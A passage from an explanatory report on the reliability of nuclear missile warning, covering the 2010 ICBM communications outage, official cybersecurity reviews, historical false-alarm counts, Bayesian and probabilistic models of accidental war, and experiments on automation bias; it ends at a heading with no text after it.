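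The second failure affected missiles rather than warning sensors. On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, one-ninth of the country's land-based force according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010). The launch centres took turns checking each missile's status. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, these queries fell out of sequence and blocked one another, like 50 people talking at once on the same walkie-talkie channel.

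The crews took about 45 minutes to diagnose and isolate the problem. *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010), an official news report, quotes a spokesman as saying that the crews had received "unverifiable info". Security teams then spent several hours visiting all 50 sites to check whether anyone had interfered with the missiles, and found no sign of sabotage. Three days after the failure, officials were still analysing the cause.

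Investigators first suspected a faulty circuit board. Pessin (2010) reports in *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* that the same type of part had failed at two other control centres in the late 1990s. The Union of Concerned Scientists says the eventual explanation was a circuit card installed incorrectly during routine maintenance.

Officials said the missiles could not have launched accidentally and an airborne control centre could still have launched them if ordered. Blair was more worried that the underground crews temporarily could not detect and cancel an unauthorised launch. Nobody seems to have mistaken the failure for a missile attack, so it was less dangerous than the one in 1961. But it took hours to rule out physical interference at 50 known locations, and a warning crew that suspected an intruder would have only minutes.

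### What the public assessments examined

The Defense Science Board's report, the broadest official review, concluded that the United States "cannot be confident" that its critical computer systems would work during an attack by a sophisticated opponent. The board's 24-member task force spent 18 months on the study and heard more than 50 briefings.

The board ranked attackers in six tiers. The lowest mostly exploit known weaknesses, while the highest can spend years and billions of dollars creating weaknesses in well-protected systems. The board placed only a few countries in the top two tiers, including the United States, China and Russia. It reported that nobody had tested most American nuclear systems from end to end against an attack at that level. A 2007 Air Force study had covered only part of the problem for ICBMs.

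Some of the board's evidence came from exercises in which small teams of friendly attackers used tools available on the internet. These teams often disrupted an exercise so badly that organisers had to restart it without them. This is strong evidence of weakness in ordinary military networks, but the unclassified report describes no such test on a missile warning crew. The board also found no existing measure of how secure a given system was.

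The board was more optimistic about deterrence. It thought that a very large cyberattack would leave enough clues for investigators to identify who was behind it, and that the few countries able to mount one had much to lose. But it acknowledged that tracing an isolated attack could be slow and difficult. Deterrence might discourage a state from breaking into the warning system, but a crew with three minutes to verify a warning could not wait for investigators to determine whether a break-in had occurred.

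GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) drew on the Pentagon's tests of weapons in development. The testers took control of systems relatively easily and worked largely undetected. Undetected intrusion is especially worrying for a warning crew, who might have no reason to suspect their displays. According to HSToday's *Defense Dept Just Beginning to Grapple with Scale of Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, officials in charge of the weapons believed their systems were secure and dismissed some of the test results as unrealistic.

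GAO's evidence was incomplete because the Pentagon had not tested every system. Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018) notes that GAO therefore expected the known weaknesses to be a small fraction of the total. Secrecy also limited what GAO could publish. GPS World reproduces a diagram from the report that illustrates the problems with a fictitious weapon, so readers cannot tell whether any of them affected missile warning.

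GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes, including new missile warning satellites and Sentinel, the planned replacement for the Minuteman missile. It tracks whether programmes complete important cybersecurity assessments on time. This is useful for oversight, but completing an assessment does not prove that a system is secure, and the report relies on documents, interviews and a questionnaire sent to the programme offices.

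A more relevant audit is now under way. In January 2026, the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Cybersecurity* (2026) announced a review of how effectively the Pentagon has reduced cyber risks in "high-risk" nuclear command systems. The announcement contains no findings and does not list the systems to be examined. The Pentagon's own inspectors opened this audit 13 years after the Defense Science Board's warning, which suggests that they still consider the risk serious.

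Outside experts have looked more directly at how false data could mislead leaders. The Chatham House research paper *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (Unal and Lewis, 2018) covers weaknesses in equipment, suppliers and human behaviour. Unal and Lewis were concerned that manipulated data, jammed communications or faked signals could affect a decision to launch, according to Computer Weekly's *Nuclear weapons cyber attack risk relatively high says report*. They had little public information to work with. Professional Security reports that there is some about American systems but very little about those of other nuclear states.

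In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for regular independent "fail-safe reviews" in every nuclear-armed country. Its article *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that governments have only a limited understanding of the risks, including how AI could influence the interpretation of warnings. The group runs a programme promoting these reviews, and the article presents no new test results.

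### Are old systems safer?

One reply to these worries is that old, isolated equipment is hard for an intruder to reach. Unal's account supports this, since an attacker would need the skill to get into closed networks. ExecutiveGov quotes a GAO report in which officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, said current weapons generally contain little computer technology at risk because they are so old. A later Defense Science Board report advised against making new nuclear weapons systems "networked by default", according to Federal News Network.

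Isolating a system helps, but people can still expose it through equipment, maintenance or carelessness. The 2013 report gives two examples. From the late 1970s, Soviet spies collected every keystroke from 16 electric typewriters in American diplomatic buildings in Moscow and Leningrad. The United States found out only after a tip from another intelligence service. In 2008, an infected flash drive compromised the Pentagon's classified networks.

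The argument is also stronger for warheads than for warning systems. A warhead in a silo can have almost no electronic contact with the outside world, but the warning network has to carry data from distant sensors to several command posts within about a minute. Even in 1961, it depended on commercial telephone lines.

Old equipment eventually needs replacing, and GAO says most American nuclear bombers, missiles and submarines are near or past the end of their planned lives. ExecutiveGov reports that the new warheads due by the end of the decade may contain more computer technology. When GAO reviewed the warhead agency, it found little assurance that subcontractors were protecting sensitive information. The Pentagon's major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver anything usable, so crews will probably work with a mixture of old and new equipment for a long time.

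New equipment could improve security if engineers design it to detect intruders and keep important data paths separate. The Defense Science Board recommended better network monitoring and told the Pentagon to isolate old systems it could not keep up to date. Using different hardware and software at different command posts would make it harder for one intrusion to deceive them all. NORAD's backup computer offered this kind of protection in 1980. However, differences between computers can make the posts' displays harder to compare.

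## How often warnings are false, and how much a second source proves

Even without an intruder, agreement between displays can prove less than it seems to, because false warnings are common and no country with these warning systems has ever come under nuclear attack. The base rate is the share of all warnings of a given kind, before any are checked, that are real attacks. When it is very low, most warnings that pass one good check will still be false, because so many were false to begin with.

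### The published counts

Hart and Goldwater report that officers held 1,544 routine Missile Display Conferences in 1979, which dealt with harmless detections or with changes to the sensors that might produce odd readings. Officers held another 78 that year to evaluate detections that might threaten North America. For the first half of 1980, Hart and Goldwater count 2,159 routine conferences and 69 to evaluate possible threats.

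Over those 18 months there were four Threat Assessment Conferences. If all four grew out of the 147 possible threats, 2.7 percent of the threats escalated. This percentage is rough because the senators describe computer errors separately from detections, and the 147 may not include them. Without the two conferences that arose from computer errors, the share would be 1.4 percent. The duty officer called one of the four conferences, on 3 June 1980, to end the incident, not because the warning had become more convincing as officers examined it.

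Marsh obtained a longer series from the Air Force's Space Command in 1984.

| Year | Routine conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat Assessment Conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

In seven years, officers held 999 conferences on possible threats and six Threat Assessment Conferences. None of the warnings came from a real attack. The number of possible threats rose almost sixfold. Marsh offers three explanations: new and more sensitive sensors needed calibrating and testing, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the criteria for calling a conference. She does not estimate how much each contributed.

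Escalation stopped after 1980, although there were 659 possible threats in the next three years. Better equipment may have helped, but Marsh writes that the procedure had changed too. If a sensor site detected no launch, NORAD's commander would now probably look for a fault instead of calling a Threat Assessment Conference. She also claims that in all six earlier cases the site had detected nothing. Hart and Goldwater contradict this by tracing one conference to a rocket body that the Mount Hebo radar detected and another to real Soviet launches.

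These are the last yearly counts available. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, write that NORAD has chosen not to release false alarm rates since the mid-1980s. The 1983 figure averages about five possible threats a week, consistent with Blair's 2007 remark that events set off the assessment procedure almost daily. There is little reason to think the alarms have stopped. According to the National Security Archive, Brown told Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable, even as the Pentagon tried to prevent a repeat of the 1979 and 1980 errors.

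### From a count to a probability

With no real attack in 999 conferences, the base rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. This follows from the usual 95 percent limit of about 3/*n* for something that has not happened in *n* independent trials. A more precise estimate requires someone to judge how often a real attack is likely to occur.

All the figures in the following example are invented except the 78 alerts a year. Suppose that a real attack comes once in a thousand years. In that time there would be 78,000 false alerts, so the odds that any one alert is real are about 1 to 78,000. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a new piece of evidence:

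new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the attack is real) / P(evidence if the alarm is false)

Suppose a second source always reports a real attack and wrongly supports one false alarm in a hundred. Its support multiplies the odds that the attack is real by 1/0.01, or 100. If several such sources err independently, each one that supports the warning multiplies the odds by a further 100. The starting odds already reflect the signal that raised the alert, so that signal does not count as one of these sources.

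| Extra sources that support the warning | Calm | Crisis | Calm, sources share a fault | Crisis, sources share a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001% | 0.16% | 0.001% | 0.16% |
| One | 0.1% | 13% | 0.1% | 13% |
| Two | 11% | 94% | 1.2% | 59% |
| Three | 93% | 99.9% | 1.3% | 61% |

In calm conditions, one supporting source makes an attack a hundred times likelier, but the probability is still only about 0.1 percent. These percentages depend heavily on the invented inputs. If attacks came once a century instead of once a millennium, two supporting sources would raise the probability to 56 percent instead of 11. If attacks still came once a millennium but the sources were better, each multiplying the odds by 1,000 instead of 100, two would raise it to 93 percent.

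Most of the 78 alerts probably looked nothing like a mass attack, so a crew that sees hundreds of missiles should compare its warning with the much smaller number of false alarms that looked equally serious. There were six Threat Assessment Conferences in seven years, or roughly one a year. If false alarms that serious come once a year and real attacks once in a thousand years, the starting odds of a real attack are 1 to 1,000. One extra source raises the probability to 9 percent, and two raise it to 91 percent. This supports Marsh's view that a mass launch is easier to judge than a single missile, as long as a computer fault did not create the large number of missiles.

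Whether a 0.1 percent probability of attack is high enough to act on depends on the action. If a precaution does harm *C* and would prevent a loss *L* in a real attack, it is worth taking when the probability of attack is above *C*/*L*. Starting bomber engines does very little harm compared with losing the bombers, so it can be sensible even when the warning is almost certainly false. Launching missiles because of a false alarm would be a catastrophe, so a launch would need far stronger evidence, if any evidence could be strong enough. This is a good reason to escalate in steps, starting with measures that do little harm and can be reversed.

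### The same warning in a crisis

The crisis columns are based on a hypothetical 1 percent chance of an attack during a 30-day crisis. At 78 false alerts a year, about 6.4 would come in that time, so the starting odds would be 0.01 to 6.4, or about 1 to 640. In this example, the crisis raises the odds by slightly more than one good source does.

A crew is right to consider this, but the crisis isn't evidence that a missile is in the air. In a 1993 book quoted by Barrett and colleagues, Blair wrote that NORAD "in effect assigned equal weight" to infrared satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, meaning information about an enemy's intentions and preparations. Support from any two was enough for high confidence. Blair therefore thought that tension and one false alarm from a sensor could convince NORAD that an attack was under way.

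In the example, an alert from one sensor during the crisis has a 0.16 percent chance of being real, but under the rule Blair describes it could have justified "high confidence". Intelligence that raised the estimated chance of an attack well above 1 percent would justify more concern, but it still could not confirm the warning.

### When the sources share a fault

The multiplication works only if the sources make mistakes independently. Suppose each source still wrongly supports one false alarm in a hundred, but a tenth of those mistakes come from a common-cause failure that affects all the sources at once. That shared fault will make all of them wrongly support one false alarm in a thousand.

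If the two sources were independent, both would be wrong in one of every 10,000 false alarms (0.01 × 0.01). With the shared fault, both are wrong in about 11 of every 10,000. Their agreement therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by about 925 instead of 10,000, and the probability of an attack in calm conditions is 1.2 percent instead of 11 percent.

Adding more sources with the same weakness hardly helps. If *c* is the share of false alarms in which the common fault affects every source, their agreement cannot multiply the odds by more than 1/*c*. In the example the limit is 1,000, so a third source raises the probability only from 1.2 to 1.3 percent, and even a hundred sources would not raise it further.

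During the assessment window, the best extra source for an ICBM warning is usually a second satellite. Sharing a ground station with the first satellite would limit how much evidence the second could add.

### When a working sensor sees nothing

A sensor that detects nothing can also provide evidence. Suppose it misses 1 in 100 attacks and detects nothing in 99 of 100 false alarms. An empty display then multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.01/0.99, or about 1/99. In the crisis example, this would lower the odds from 1 in 640 to about 1 in 63,000, close to the starting odds in calm conditions.

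If a working sensor that should have detected an attack does not, the odds that the attack is real fall by about as much as a detection would raise them. Dismissing a warning is easier than confirming one because the odds strongly favour a false alarm from the start. In calm conditions, the crew needs three supporting sources to reach a 93 percent probability that the attack is real, but one missing detection of this kind is a very good reason to dismiss the warning. The crew can get this evidence from a satellite at once, without waiting for radar.

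On the afternoon of 21 June 1978, the Pentagon called a Threat Assessment Conference about a warning from the North Dakota radar, which tracks ICBMs late in their flight (Odom 1978, *Daily Report Item*). Odom wrote that an attack was very unlikely from the beginning because this radar was one of the last systems in the warning sequence, so other sensors should have detected any missiles first. The conference still lasted seven minutes, until NORAD found a computer mistake.

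When a sensor detects nothing, the odds of a real attack fall, and they fall further the more likely the sensor was to have detected an attack by then. At minute 4 of Blair's timetable, an empty radar screen leaves the odds almost unchanged. If the radars would have detected half of all real attacks by minute 12, an empty screen then would roughly halve the odds. By minute 15, an empty screen could lower them a hundredfold.

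The crew also has to know that the sensor is working. Barrett and colleagues, again quoting Blair, report that NORAD worried that saboteurs might have caused an unexplained sensor failure. In a nuclear crisis, it was prepared to treat such a failure as a positive sign of attack. Officers could therefore become more suspicious if a radar stopped working, even though a working radar that found nothing would be evidence against an attack. The crew also can't get such evidence from a satellite whose own false signal raised the alert.

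### Models that require a coincidence

Several researchers have tried to calculate how often false alarms could lead to war. Marsh describes an early model by Bernard Bereanu that linked the American and Soviet warning and launch systems so that a false alarm in one would automatically set off the others. Marsh objects that people judge the warning at every step and that a separate computer system controls the launch.

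In Marsh's model, the risk of accidental war depends on what evidence the president requires before launching. She counts six Threat Assessment Conferences in six years, or one serious false alarm a year. (Her table covers seven years, but this makes little difference.) If the president would launch on a warning from one kind of sensor, the expected wait for an accidental war could be as short as a year. She calls this a lower limit because the alarm would have to last long enough to persuade the president.

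If the president insists on both satellites and radar, two false alarms have to overlap. Marsh assumes that they arrive at random and independently at a rate λ, so that the chance of another within *k* minutes is

P = 1 − e^(−λ*k*) ≈ λ*k*.

An ICBM's flight lasts about 30 minutes, and she allows three minutes to carry out a launch order, so the second alarm must begin within 27 minutes of the first. At one alarm a year, the chance of this is 27 minutes out of the year's 525,600, or about 1 in 19,467, so she expects to wait at least 19,467 years. For submarine missiles, she uses a nine-minute window and gets 58,400 years.

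Marsh regards these waits as minimums, because her calculation does not require the two alarms to come from different kinds of sensor. But the waits depend almost completely on the false alarms being independent. If one serious false alarm in a hundred came from a fault that affected both satellite and radar data, the wait would be about a hundred years. The chip that failed in June 1980 left the direct sensor displays correct, but within minutes it caused two kinds of false attack warning at SAC, which were clearly not independent.

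### Models of alarms that last too long

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) estimated in *Accidental Nuclear War* that, if the superpowers were ready to launch on warning, there would be about a 50 percent chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack during a lengthy crisis.

In their model, one alarm is enough if officers fail to resolve it within the decision time, the period before leaders must launch or risk losing the ability to do so. They assume that the time needed to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution. If the average is *y* minutes and the decision time is *w* minutes, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved when time runs out is

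P = e^(−*w*/*y*).

Barrett and colleagues later adapted this model, using 3.5 minutes as the most likely value for *y*. They estimate that American leaders prepared to act on one kind of sensor would most likely have 20.25 minutes to decide in an ICBM attack and 3.25 minutes in a submarine attack. With these values, officers would fail to resolve 0.3 percent of false ICBM alarms and 40 percent of false submarine alarms in time.

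At the 1983 rate, about 21 possible threats would come up in a 30-day crisis. The chance of at least one unresolved alarm would be about 6 percent if all of them looked like ICBM attacks, and nearly 100 percent if all looked like submarine attacks. The chance therefore depends heavily on how many alarms seem to involve submarines. Wallace and colleagues calculated it as 50 percent.

Marsh therefore disagrees with Wallace and colleagues about the effect of short flight times. In Marsh's model, a shorter flight makes an accident less likely because two false alarms have less time to coincide, while in the other model it makes an accident more likely because officers have less time to find the mistake. Wallace and colleagues describe the problem of a short deadline better, but an alarm can be unresolved without being convincing. In the Bayes example, an alert during a crisis still has only a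 0.16 percent chance of being real if nobody has supported or dismissed it, so leaders would be under great pressure but have little evidence of an attack.

Marsh criticised an earlier version of the model, by Sennott and Crissey, on similar grounds. She objected to their broad definition of a false alarm, and also to their assumption that leaders would automatically retaliate when time ran out.

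The exponential distribution is another weak point. It implies that an alarm that has lasted ten minutes is as likely to end in the next minute as one that has just begun. But crews probably resolve the easy alarms quickly and are left with the difficult ones. With an average of 3.5 minutes, about one alarm in 1,700 would last 26 minutes or more. NORAD took at least that long to declare the warning of 3 June 1980 false, and one such case among 999 alarms doesn't contradict the distribution. However, the rare long alarms matter most, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution is based more on mathematical reasoning than on data.

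Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how likely a crisis was, so their 50 percent figure is not a yearly risk of war. Wallace told Peace Magazine that there were "too many locks on the system" for an accidental release to turn into a coordinated attack out of the blue.

### An estimate of the yearly risk

Engineers estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened by tracing the sequences of failures that could cause them. The cryptographer Martin Hellman argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that this method is promising for nuclear war but difficult to transfer from nuclear power and spaceflight.

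Barrett and colleagues used it to estimate the chance that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a false alarm. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must happen together and the alternative routes to the same result. For each route, they multiplied the yearly rate of false alarms by the probability of every further failure, and then added the routes together:

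yearly rate = Σ (rate of each kind of alarm × probabilities of the further failures).

One route to a mistaken launch begins with a false alarm serious enough for a Threat Assessment Conference. Officers would have to pass it up to the president, who would have to decide to launch. During a crisis, an ordinary alert that remained unresolved could have the same effect. Another route is a terrorist nuclear attack that one country mistakes for an attack by the other, but this contributed much less to the total.

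| Input | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis in a year | 0 to 6 percent, most likely 2 | Hellman's estimate of one to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Alerts about possible threats | 43 to 255 a year in each country | American counts, 1977–1983 |
| Threat Assessment Conferences | None or two a year | American counts, 1977–1983 |
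| Average time to resolve an alert | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Earlier models |
| Chance that leaders launch after a false alarm reaches them in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100 percent | No known cases |
| The same chance in calm conditions | 0 to 100 percent, with low values likelier | One case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995 |

Barrett and colleagues had a computer draw values from these ranges 10,000 times. In the preprint, which differs in places from the published article, the estimated chance of such a war averaged 2 percent a year, with a median of 0.9 percent, or about once in 110 years. The middle 90 percent of the results ran from 0.02 to 7 percent. When they assumed that leaders would never launch on a false alarm in calm conditions, the average fell to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent.

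The least certain input is what leaders would do. For an event that has not happened in *n* opportunities, Barrett and colleagues use the probability distribution

*f*(*p*) = (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)^*n*,

which has an average of 1/(*n* + 2). With no known cases, this gives leaders a one in two chance of launching after a false alarm reaches them in a crisis. With one case, it gives them a one in three chance in calm conditions. These figures come from having almost no data, not from any evidence that leaders are so willing to launch, and the authors say that the model's shortcomings may be most obvious here.

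In the same formula, lowering the rate of false alarms reduces the risk, but by less than the rate falls. This is because when officers have kept fewer past alarms from the president, the formula gives a higher chance that they would pass on the next one. Better equipment would not make officers less careful, so the higher chance comes from how the model handles missing evidence.

History is only a weak test of the yearly risk of war. If no war has happened in 37 years, a yearly risk above about 8 percent is hard to believe, because at 8 percent the chance of 37 years without a war is less than 5 percent (0.92³⁷). But the record fits a yearly risk of either 2 percent or 0.2 percent well, since the chance of 37 years without a war would be 47 percent at the higher risk and 93 percent at the lower.

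Barrett and colleagues compare their median, which covers only mistaken launches, with Hellman's earlier estimate of about 1 percent a year for nuclear war from any cause. If both were right, false alarms would account for nearly all the risk, which seems doubtful.

They also assume that the Russian system works much like the American one, that alarm rates have hardly changed since 1983, and that false alarms are no more frequent in a crisis. The assumption about crises is probably too optimistic. *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a later paper by Barrett for RAND, lists training exercises among the events that one country could mistake for an attack, and such activity could well increase when relations are bad. The authors think that some of their inputs are too high, but that the model could still underestimate the total because it leaves out many possible failures. They advise readers to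 rely more on the ranges and overall trends than on any single number.

One of those trends concerns decision time, which was among the inputs that most affected the result. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each could trust that the other had done so, the median would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year. This comparison is more useful than either figure alone because both rest on the same guesses about how leaders would behave.

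## Experiments on people checking alerts under time pressure

Barrett and colleagues assumed that officers take about 3.5 minutes on average to resolve an alert. They took this figure from earlier models rather than from timing officers at work. To measure it, researchers could show warning crews a mix of realistic attacks and false alarms, allow three minutes for each, and count how many false alarms the crews dismissed and how many attacks they missed.

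No public experiment seems to have tested how well crews can verify a nuclear attack warning in two to three minutes. The military may well have unpublished results, since censors removed the performance measures from the 2011 STRATCOM instruction. Even in a well-designed test, the crews would know that no missiles were coming. They might dismiss warnings more freely than on duty, or believe them more readily because exercises usually include an attack.

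The closest publicly available studies tested pilots, students and members of the public. Most are about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without weighing evidence against it.

### A false fire warning in the cockpit

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots used to "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the researchers reminded them before the flight of five indicators of an engine fire besides the computer's alert. The computer then announced a fire that the other indicators did not support, and nearly all the pilots shut the engine down.

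Afterwards, the same pilots wrote on a questionnaire that the computer's message was not enough to diagnose a fire. They also said that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running, which they had not done.

Mosier and colleagues found that pilots explaining their decisions were also likely to "remember" signs they would have expected to see but that had not been there. The false alarm records may contain the same kind of error, because much of the evidence of what officers noticed comes from what they said later, including Petrov's account of his reasoning. An officer could, for example, honestly remember checking a display he never looked at.

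The pilots' situation resembled a warning crew's in that a computer reported an emergency, better evidence was within reach, and waiting seemed dangerous. But Aviation Today mentions no fixed deadline, and shutting down an engine was less serious than reporting an attack with high confidence. An airliner can fly with one engine off, so the shutdown was more like starting bomber engines as a precaution.

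In November 1979, real warning officers did much better than the pilots. According to Brown, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that their direct displays contradicted the attack shown on NORAD's displays. These officers had seen only false alarms, while pilots have good reason to expect a fire warning to be real. Judging warnings was also the officers' main job, whereas the pilots had to do it while flying an aircraft.

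### Why people follow a wrong instruction

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, describes a simpler experiment with 80 university students. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. In eight sessions of a little over eight minutes each, the students had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. A gauge returned to normal after 10 seconds if the student did not press the button.

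Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. Skitka had told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

The students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65 percent, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for the students without the aid. Overall, the students with the aid still did better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for the others.

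The students thought that about 82 percent of the aid's instructions were right, when the true figure was 94 percent, so blind faith in the aid does not explain these mistakes well. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map were much more likely to follow its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). They seem to have left the checking to the aid even though they knew it was fallible.

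Skitka then asked 70 students to imagine flying a twin-engine plane. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students chose 18 times which engine to turn off, and each time Skitka told them how reliable the computer and the gauges were. The students generally followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer.

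Skitka concluded from this that people in the simulator had probably not looked at the gauges. If they had seen the gauges but trusted the computer more, the students in the imaginary plane should have favoured the computer too. This explanation fits the warning crews of 1980, whose screens showed the sensors' reports alongside the computer's output, which made the contradiction hard to overlook.

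However, the students on the imaginary flight had no joystick to operate and no gauge about to reset, so having more time and attention than in the simulator could also explain why they chose well. In the simulator, the aid always recommended doing something, and people may prefer action to inaction. The imaginary flight could not test this because both sources recommended turning off an engine.

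These figures can't be applied directly to missile warning because a student who followed every instruction from the aid would have been right 94 percent of the time. By contrast, none of the 999 possible threats that officers assessed between 1977 and 1983 was a real attack. A crew with that experience has much less reason to follow the computer automatically, so 65 percent is probably too high an estimate of how often they would believe a false alarm. The same experience could make them slower to believe a real attack.

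### Long watches, rare attacks, repeated false alarms and haste

Psychologists have studied several other effects that could change how a crew judges a warning. The table shows which mistake each makes more likely.

| Effect | What people tend to do | Likelier mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Follow a wrong instruction | Believing a false alarm |
| Automation bias | Overlook what the computer has not reported | Missing an attack |
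| Long watches | Notice fewer signals as time passes | Missing an attack |
| Rare targets | Demand stronger evidence before reporting one | Missing an attack |
| Repeated false alarms | Respond slowly, weakly or not at all | Missing an attack |
| Haste | Check less and rely more on what they expected | Either, depending on what they expected |

Research on long watches grew out of radar work in the Second World War. People looking for faint, occasional signals usually detect fewer of them as a watch goes on, and much of the decline can come in the first half hour. Missile warning crews are partly protected from this decline because computers pick out possible launches for them and frequent launches elsewhere in the world give them something to do. Loss of attention is more likely to delay their first check or make them overlook a signal that the computer failed to report.

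The students in Skitka's experiment worked on the task for a little over an hour, with a break halfway through, which is much shorter than a normal duty shift. Those without the aid missed only 3 percent of the six critical events, so an hour of watching caused few misses by itself, while relying on the aid caused many.

In laboratory searches modelled on airport baggage screening, people also miss a larger share of weapons when few bags contain one. They may be paying attention but have come to expect to find nothing.

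A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that a crew member combines all the evidence into an impression of strength *x*. In false alarms, *x* varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and in real attacks it varies around 3 with the same spread. The crew member reports an attack if *x* is above a threshold *t*. If a fraction *p* of alerts are real, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes is

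*t* = 3/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/3.

| Share of alerts that are real | Best threshold | Real attacks missed | False alarms believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 22% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 3.0 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 3.8 | 79% | Under 0.01% |

The evidence is equally clear in every row, but someone trying to be right as often as possible will still miss a larger share of attacks as attacks become rarer. When only one alert in a thousand is real, this person makes very few mistakes in total but misses about four attacks in five.

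The model counts a missed attack as no worse than a false report. If a miss is *k* times as bad, the best threshold becomes

*t* = 3/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/(*kp*))/3.

With one real alert in a thousand and *k* = 1,000, the threshold returns to about 1.5, and the crew misses about 7 percent of attacks and believes about 7 percent of false alarms. That false-alarm rate could be acceptable for a reversible precaution but would be far too high for a launch. Crews therefore need a low threshold for reporting some concern and a much higher one for expressing high confidence.

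Airport X-ray machines help screeners stay alert by inserting fake images of weapons among the real bags. Doing the same on a live warning display would be much more dangerous. In November 1979, test data on NORAD's live display caused fighters to take off. Crews can practise on separate equipment, but then they know the attack is not real.

False alarms also change behaviour because people learn that an alarm is usually wrong. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit warnings about other aircraft, treats the person and the alerting system as a team because the system's misses and false alerts both affect their joint performance.

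Making missile-warning sensors more sensitive could therefore lead a crew to recognise fewer attacks. In an invented example, a computer detects 99 percent of attacks and the crew believes 90 percent of those it reports, so together they recognise 89 percent. Engineers then lower the computer's threshold until it detects 99.9 percent. If the extra false alerts make the crew more sceptical and they believe only 85 percent of the real ones, the combined figure falls to 85 percent. This is why engineers can't judge a warning system by its sensors alone.

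The scepticism that false alarms produce can be useful, as it was on 6 June 1980, but it could also lead a crew to dismiss a real attack.

People are less accurate when they hurry because they have less time to gather evidence. If each look at a display gives independent information, the ability to tell attacks from false alarms grows roughly with the square root of the number of looks. Suppose attacks and false alarms are equally common and one look lets a person judge correctly 69 percent of the time. Four looks would raise this to 84 percent and nine to 93 percent.

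A warning crew might gain much less from extra checks, because two screens may show the same satellite data and radar usually cannot help yet. Neither Skitka's experiment nor a 2025 experiment on factory alarms compared similar groups under different deadlines, so they cannot show how much another minute would help.

People rely more on their expectations when they have less evidence. The students in Skitka's experiment had an aid that was usually right, so time pressure probably made them more likely to follow it. Warning crews expect false alarms, so time pressure could make them more likely to dismiss a real attack. In a crisis, their expectations could change and make them more likely to accept a false alarm as real.

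### Advice from AI in national security decisions

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn studied how people use AI advice in a national security setting. They combined research suggesting that people often have too much confidence in AI with research suggesting that people become more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rise.

Horowitz and Kahn gave an identification task to a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Some participants received help from an AI system and others from a person, and the researchers varied how competent they said the helper was. They registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to pick a theory to fit the results.

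People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little more knowledge, then levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited knowledge overestimate how much they understand. The results also depended on how difficult the task was, how much people trusted AI in general and how competent the helper was said to be.

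This study has a much larger and more varied sample than the simulator experiments, but its participants were less like a warning crew. They were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task, with no duty procedure and no colleagues at other command posts. The results suggest that a short introduction to an AI tool could leave a crew overconfident in it. They do not show that AI experts would judge missile warnings well, because someone can understand how an algorithm works without knowing how sunlight can cause a satellite to report a false launch.

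The effect of high stakes is also uncertain. If people trust algorithms less when more is at risk, a warning crew should be better at rejecting false alarms and slower to accept a real attack. But Skitka found that students chose the same way whether their imaginary plane was near an airport or far from one. The danger was imaginary in both experiments, so neither is a good test of how people behave when a mistake could kill millions of people.

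### Experiments on the president's decision

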